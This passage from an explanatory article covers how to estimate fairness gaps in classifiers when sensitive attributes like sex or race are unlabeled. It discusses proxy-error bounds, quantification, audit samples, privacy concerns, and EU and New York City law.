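$$B - U_1 S \;\le\; \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}}-\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}} \;\le\; B + U_0 S.$$

In the example, B is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and S is 1/0.2 + 1/0.2 = 10, so the bounds are 0.1 ± 0.1. The same calculation on the healthy patients instead of the sick ones gives the bounds for false-positive rates.

The formula requires that

$$\frac{U_i}{\hat{r}_i} \le \hat{\alpha}_i \le 1-\frac{U_i}{\hat{r}_i}.$$

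This means that in each guessed group, the number of detected patients and the number of missed patients must each be at least as large as the number of people put in that group by mistake. Here the guessed rates must be between 5% and 95%, and they are. An evaluator can always check this condition, but needs true labels to check whether the program makes mistakes as often on these patients as it did in the developer's test.

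The direction of the mistakes matters as well as their number:

| Women labeled men | Men labeled women | Guessed gap | Possible true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 points | 0 to 20 points |
| 200 | 0 | 10 points | 5 to 25 points |

The second row proves that the model detects the disease more often in men, although the program makes 200 mistakes in both cases.

The same reasoning gives bounds on the accuracy gap. Suppose the program labels 5,000 patients as men and 5,000 as women, with 100 mistakes in each direction, and the diagnostic model's accuracy is 85% for guessed men and 80% for guessed women. Correcting the mistakes can change each group's accuracy by at most 2 points, so the true gap is between 1 and 9 points. This range is 8 points wide, compared with 20 for true-positive rates, because accuracy is computed over healthy patients as well as sick ones.

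### What the bounds show on chest X-rays

Bharti and colleagues applied the method to CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. One network predicted whether an image showed any abnormality, and another predicted the patient's sex with an error rate of 2.3%. The true-positive rates for men and women could differ by at most about 10 percentage points. For false-positive rates, the published rates imply a weaker limit of roughly 30 points. This limit is weaker because only about one image in six was normal, so patients whose sex was predicted incorrectly could make up a much larger share of the normal images.

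The condition on the rates can fail even when the proxy is accurate. On census data from California, a proxy predicted sex with 93% accuracy, but the model under test had so few false positives that Bharti and colleagues couldn't use their bound for false-positive rates.

They also offer a way to reduce the worst-case gap, which is smallest when the range of possible gaps is centred on zero. With 100 mistakes in each direction, equal guessed rates for men and women would give a range of −10 to +10 points. With 200 women labeled men, equal guessed rates of 75% would give −5 to +15. In the second example, the developer can reduce the worst case from 15 points to 10 by leaving the guessed rates slightly unequal.

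The correction changes some predictions at random, with probabilities that depend on the original prediction and the guessed sex. A linear program finds the probabilities that centre the range with the least loss of accuracy. The printed linear program reverses the sign of ΔU in two denominators, so implementations should use the coefficients from the theorem.

On the X-rays, the correction lowered the worst-case gap in true-positive rates from about 10 percentage points to 6. But the true gap was smaller when the researchers simply equalized the rates for the guessed groups instead. They respond that a developer without true labels could not have known this. The method therefore suits someone who needs a guarantee, but it may not produce the fairest model.

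### Estimating group shares without labeling individuals

*Quantification* estimates how common a group is in a set of people without trying to identify its members. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021), this is enough to estimate demographic parity, since

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \frac{P(A=a \mid \hat{Y}=1)\,P(\hat{Y}=1)}{P(A=a)}.$$

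Suppose a bank approves 400 of 1,000 applicants, and women make up an estimated 30% of those it approves and 55% of those it refuses. That makes 120 women approved and 330 refused, an approval rate of 27%. The rate for men is 280 out of 550, or 51%, so the difference is 24 percentage points.

The obvious way to estimate the shares is to guess each person's sex and count the guesses. This works badly if the mix of people has changed since the classifier's training. A simple correction uses the classifier's own error rates:

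$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{guessed share}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

If a classifier recognises 90% of women, mistakes 10% of men for women and labels 38% of a group as women, the corrected share of women is (38 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 35%. A more advanced method, SLD, starts with each person's probability of being a woman. It averages these probabilities to estimate the share of women, uses that share to revise the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles.

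These methods need a separate dataset that records the sensitive attribute. They also assume that only the groups' shares differ between that dataset and the current data. If the women who apply today have different jobs and savings from the women in the labeled data, the correction can fail.

Fabris and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of people in the test data. The table shows the average error in the estimated demographic parity difference.

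| Dataset and attribute | Counting guesses | SLD | SLD within 10 points of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 38.2 points | 5.5 points | 85% of tests |
| COMPAS, race | 54.1 | 16.9 | 39% |
| Credit card customers, sex | 34.5 | 19.0 | 33% |

SLD was much better on all three datasets, but an average error of 17 or 19 points is larger than most of the gaps an auditor would want to measure. The changes in this test were extreme, so errors may be smaller in practice.

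The same approach can estimate each group's true-positive rate from its share of the true positives and its share of everyone with a positive outcome. To estimate the accuracy gap, the evaluator would need each group's share of the correct predictions and of all predictions. Fabris and colleagues tested the approach only for demographic parity.

### Labels for a small audit sample

The most direct solution is to ask a random sample of people for their sensitive attributes. Self-reported labels avoid the proxy's mistakes and let people describe themselves. A small sample can be enough to estimate the accuracy gap. When accuracy is about 80% in two groups, 123 people per group give an estimate to within about 10 points, using a 95% interval. Estimating a gap in true-positive rates requires 123 people per group *with a positive outcome*, which means about 1,230 people per group if only a tenth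 have one.

A small sample can also be used to correct a proxy. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on data about English and German footballers, with a program that guessed nationality from names and was wrong 25% of the time. The task was to predict whether a player earned more than the median wage. The average error in the estimated true-positive gap was:

- 8.3 points with the guessed labels alone
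- 8.4 points with true labels for 100 players and no guesses
- 5.4 points with the guesses, corrected by using the 100 true labels to estimate how much the proxy shrank the gap

The correction worked because a player's name carries little information about the age and skill ratings that the wage model used. On the Adult dataset, where the proxy's errors were related to the model's, the corrected estimate was worse than the one based on the proxy's uncorrected guesses.

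For such cases, Awasthi and colleagues suggest requesting labels for people with a positive true outcome whose group the proxy predicts with the least confidence. Their method replaces these predictions with the true labels and stops when the estimates stabilize. On the Adult dataset, it needed far fewer labels than random sampling. However, it has no theoretical guarantee, and it may never request labels for people whose group the proxy predicts confidently but wrongly.

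The main weakness of any survey is that some people refuse to answer. Suppose 60% of the women in a sample answer, and the model is 90% accurate for them but 75% accurate for the women who don't. The survey estimate for women would be 90%, but the true figure is 84%. A larger sample would reduce random error but not this bias. However, the evaluator knows the model's accuracy on everyone in the sample, so comparing people who answered with those who didn't can reveal the problem.

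### Privacy and consent

Guessing someone's race or sex can harm them even if the guess never affects a decision. Awasthi and colleagues warn that misgendering someone can cause substantial harm, and that a classifier built for an internal audit may later be used for other purposes. Fabris and colleagues note that proxies can reinforce stereotypes by treating a trait as a sign of group membership, and that fixed categories leave out people who don't fit them. People who chose not to disclose an attribute also have good reason to object when a company infers it.

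The main reply is that ignoring the attribute doesn't make a model fair. Bharti and colleagues point out that a model can learn the attribute indirectly from other data, and that nobody can correct a disparity they haven't measured. Awasthi and colleagues argue that even rough evidence of bias can help get resources for a proper evaluation.

These replies justify measuring disparities, but they don't mean that people have consented. The replies are more convincing when the method produces only group figures. Fabris and colleagues found two quantification methods that estimated demographic parity well but were poor at identifying individuals' attributes. An organisation can also have a trusted third party hold the labels and release only the totals.

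Using proxies to make decisions is harder to defend than using them for an audit. Bharti and colleagues' correction requires guessing every new patient's sex, and two patients with the same original prediction could get different results because their guessed sexes differ. US federal law prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

### When the law decides

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't special categories, so the ordinary data-protection rules apply to them. The restriction also applies when an organisation infers a special category instead of asking for it. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter rules cover data that reveal sensitive information indirectly.

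Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act of 2024 created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It also had to restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record its reasons, and delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended.

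The 2026 Digital Omnibus amended the Act. The European Commission originally proposed moving the exception to a new Article 4a and extending it to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems and models that aren't high-risk. Parliament and the Council changed parts of the proposal before adopting it, so organisations should check the final wording before relying on the wider exception. The exception allows sensitive data to be used for bias testing but doesn't specify which fairness metric to use.

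New York City's Local Law 144 does prescribe a calculation. Employers who use automated tools to screen candidates need an independent bias audit from the past year. The city's rules require the auditor to calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two:

$$\text{Impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}.$$

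If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. Neither measure uses true outcomes, so reporting an accuracy gap can't satisfy the law. In the earlier loan example, groups J and K both had 80% accuracy, so the accuracy gap is zero, but the impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67.

The city's guidance also bars auditors from using inferred demographic data, so an employer without enough labels has to collect them or use suitable test data. The law requires the comparison but sets no minimum impact ratio that would count as fair.

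### Choosing a method

The best method depends on which data are missing.

| Available data | Method | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates and prediction rates for many groups | Bounds from totals | The exact demographic parity difference, and a minimum violation of equalized odds |
| Two datasets that share a variable such as occupation | Bounds from combined data | A range for demographic parity, often a wide one |
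| Predictions, true outcomes and a proxy with known error rates | Bharti and colleagues' bounds | The largest possible gaps in error rates or accuracy |
| A separate labeled dataset, with a different mix of groups | Quantification | An estimate of demographic parity without individual labels |
| People who can be asked | Random audit sample | An estimate of any metric, if enough people answer |
| The sensitive attribute is the target | Accuracy gap | The difference in accuracy, using labels the dataset already has |

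If the law prescribes a metric, the evaluator has to start with that metric and collect whatever labels it requires. Otherwise, it is usually worth calculating bounds before collecting labels, because the bounds are sometimes narrow enough to answer the question. If they are too wide, a few hundred self-reported labels are likely to be more useful than a more accurate proxy.

The accuracy gap remains the best choice when the model predicts the sensitive attribute, or when the recorded groups matter in themselves, such as accents in speech recognition or individual users in face recognition. It is also a sensible first measure for a small labeled sample in which positive outcomes are rare, if different mistakes do similar harm.

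When there are no demographic labels, no reliable proxy and no way to ask people, an evaluator can still measure the accuracy gap between classes, recorded groups or clusters. A large gap is a reason to investigate who is in the worst-served group. The evaluator still has reason to look for demographic data if the gap is small.
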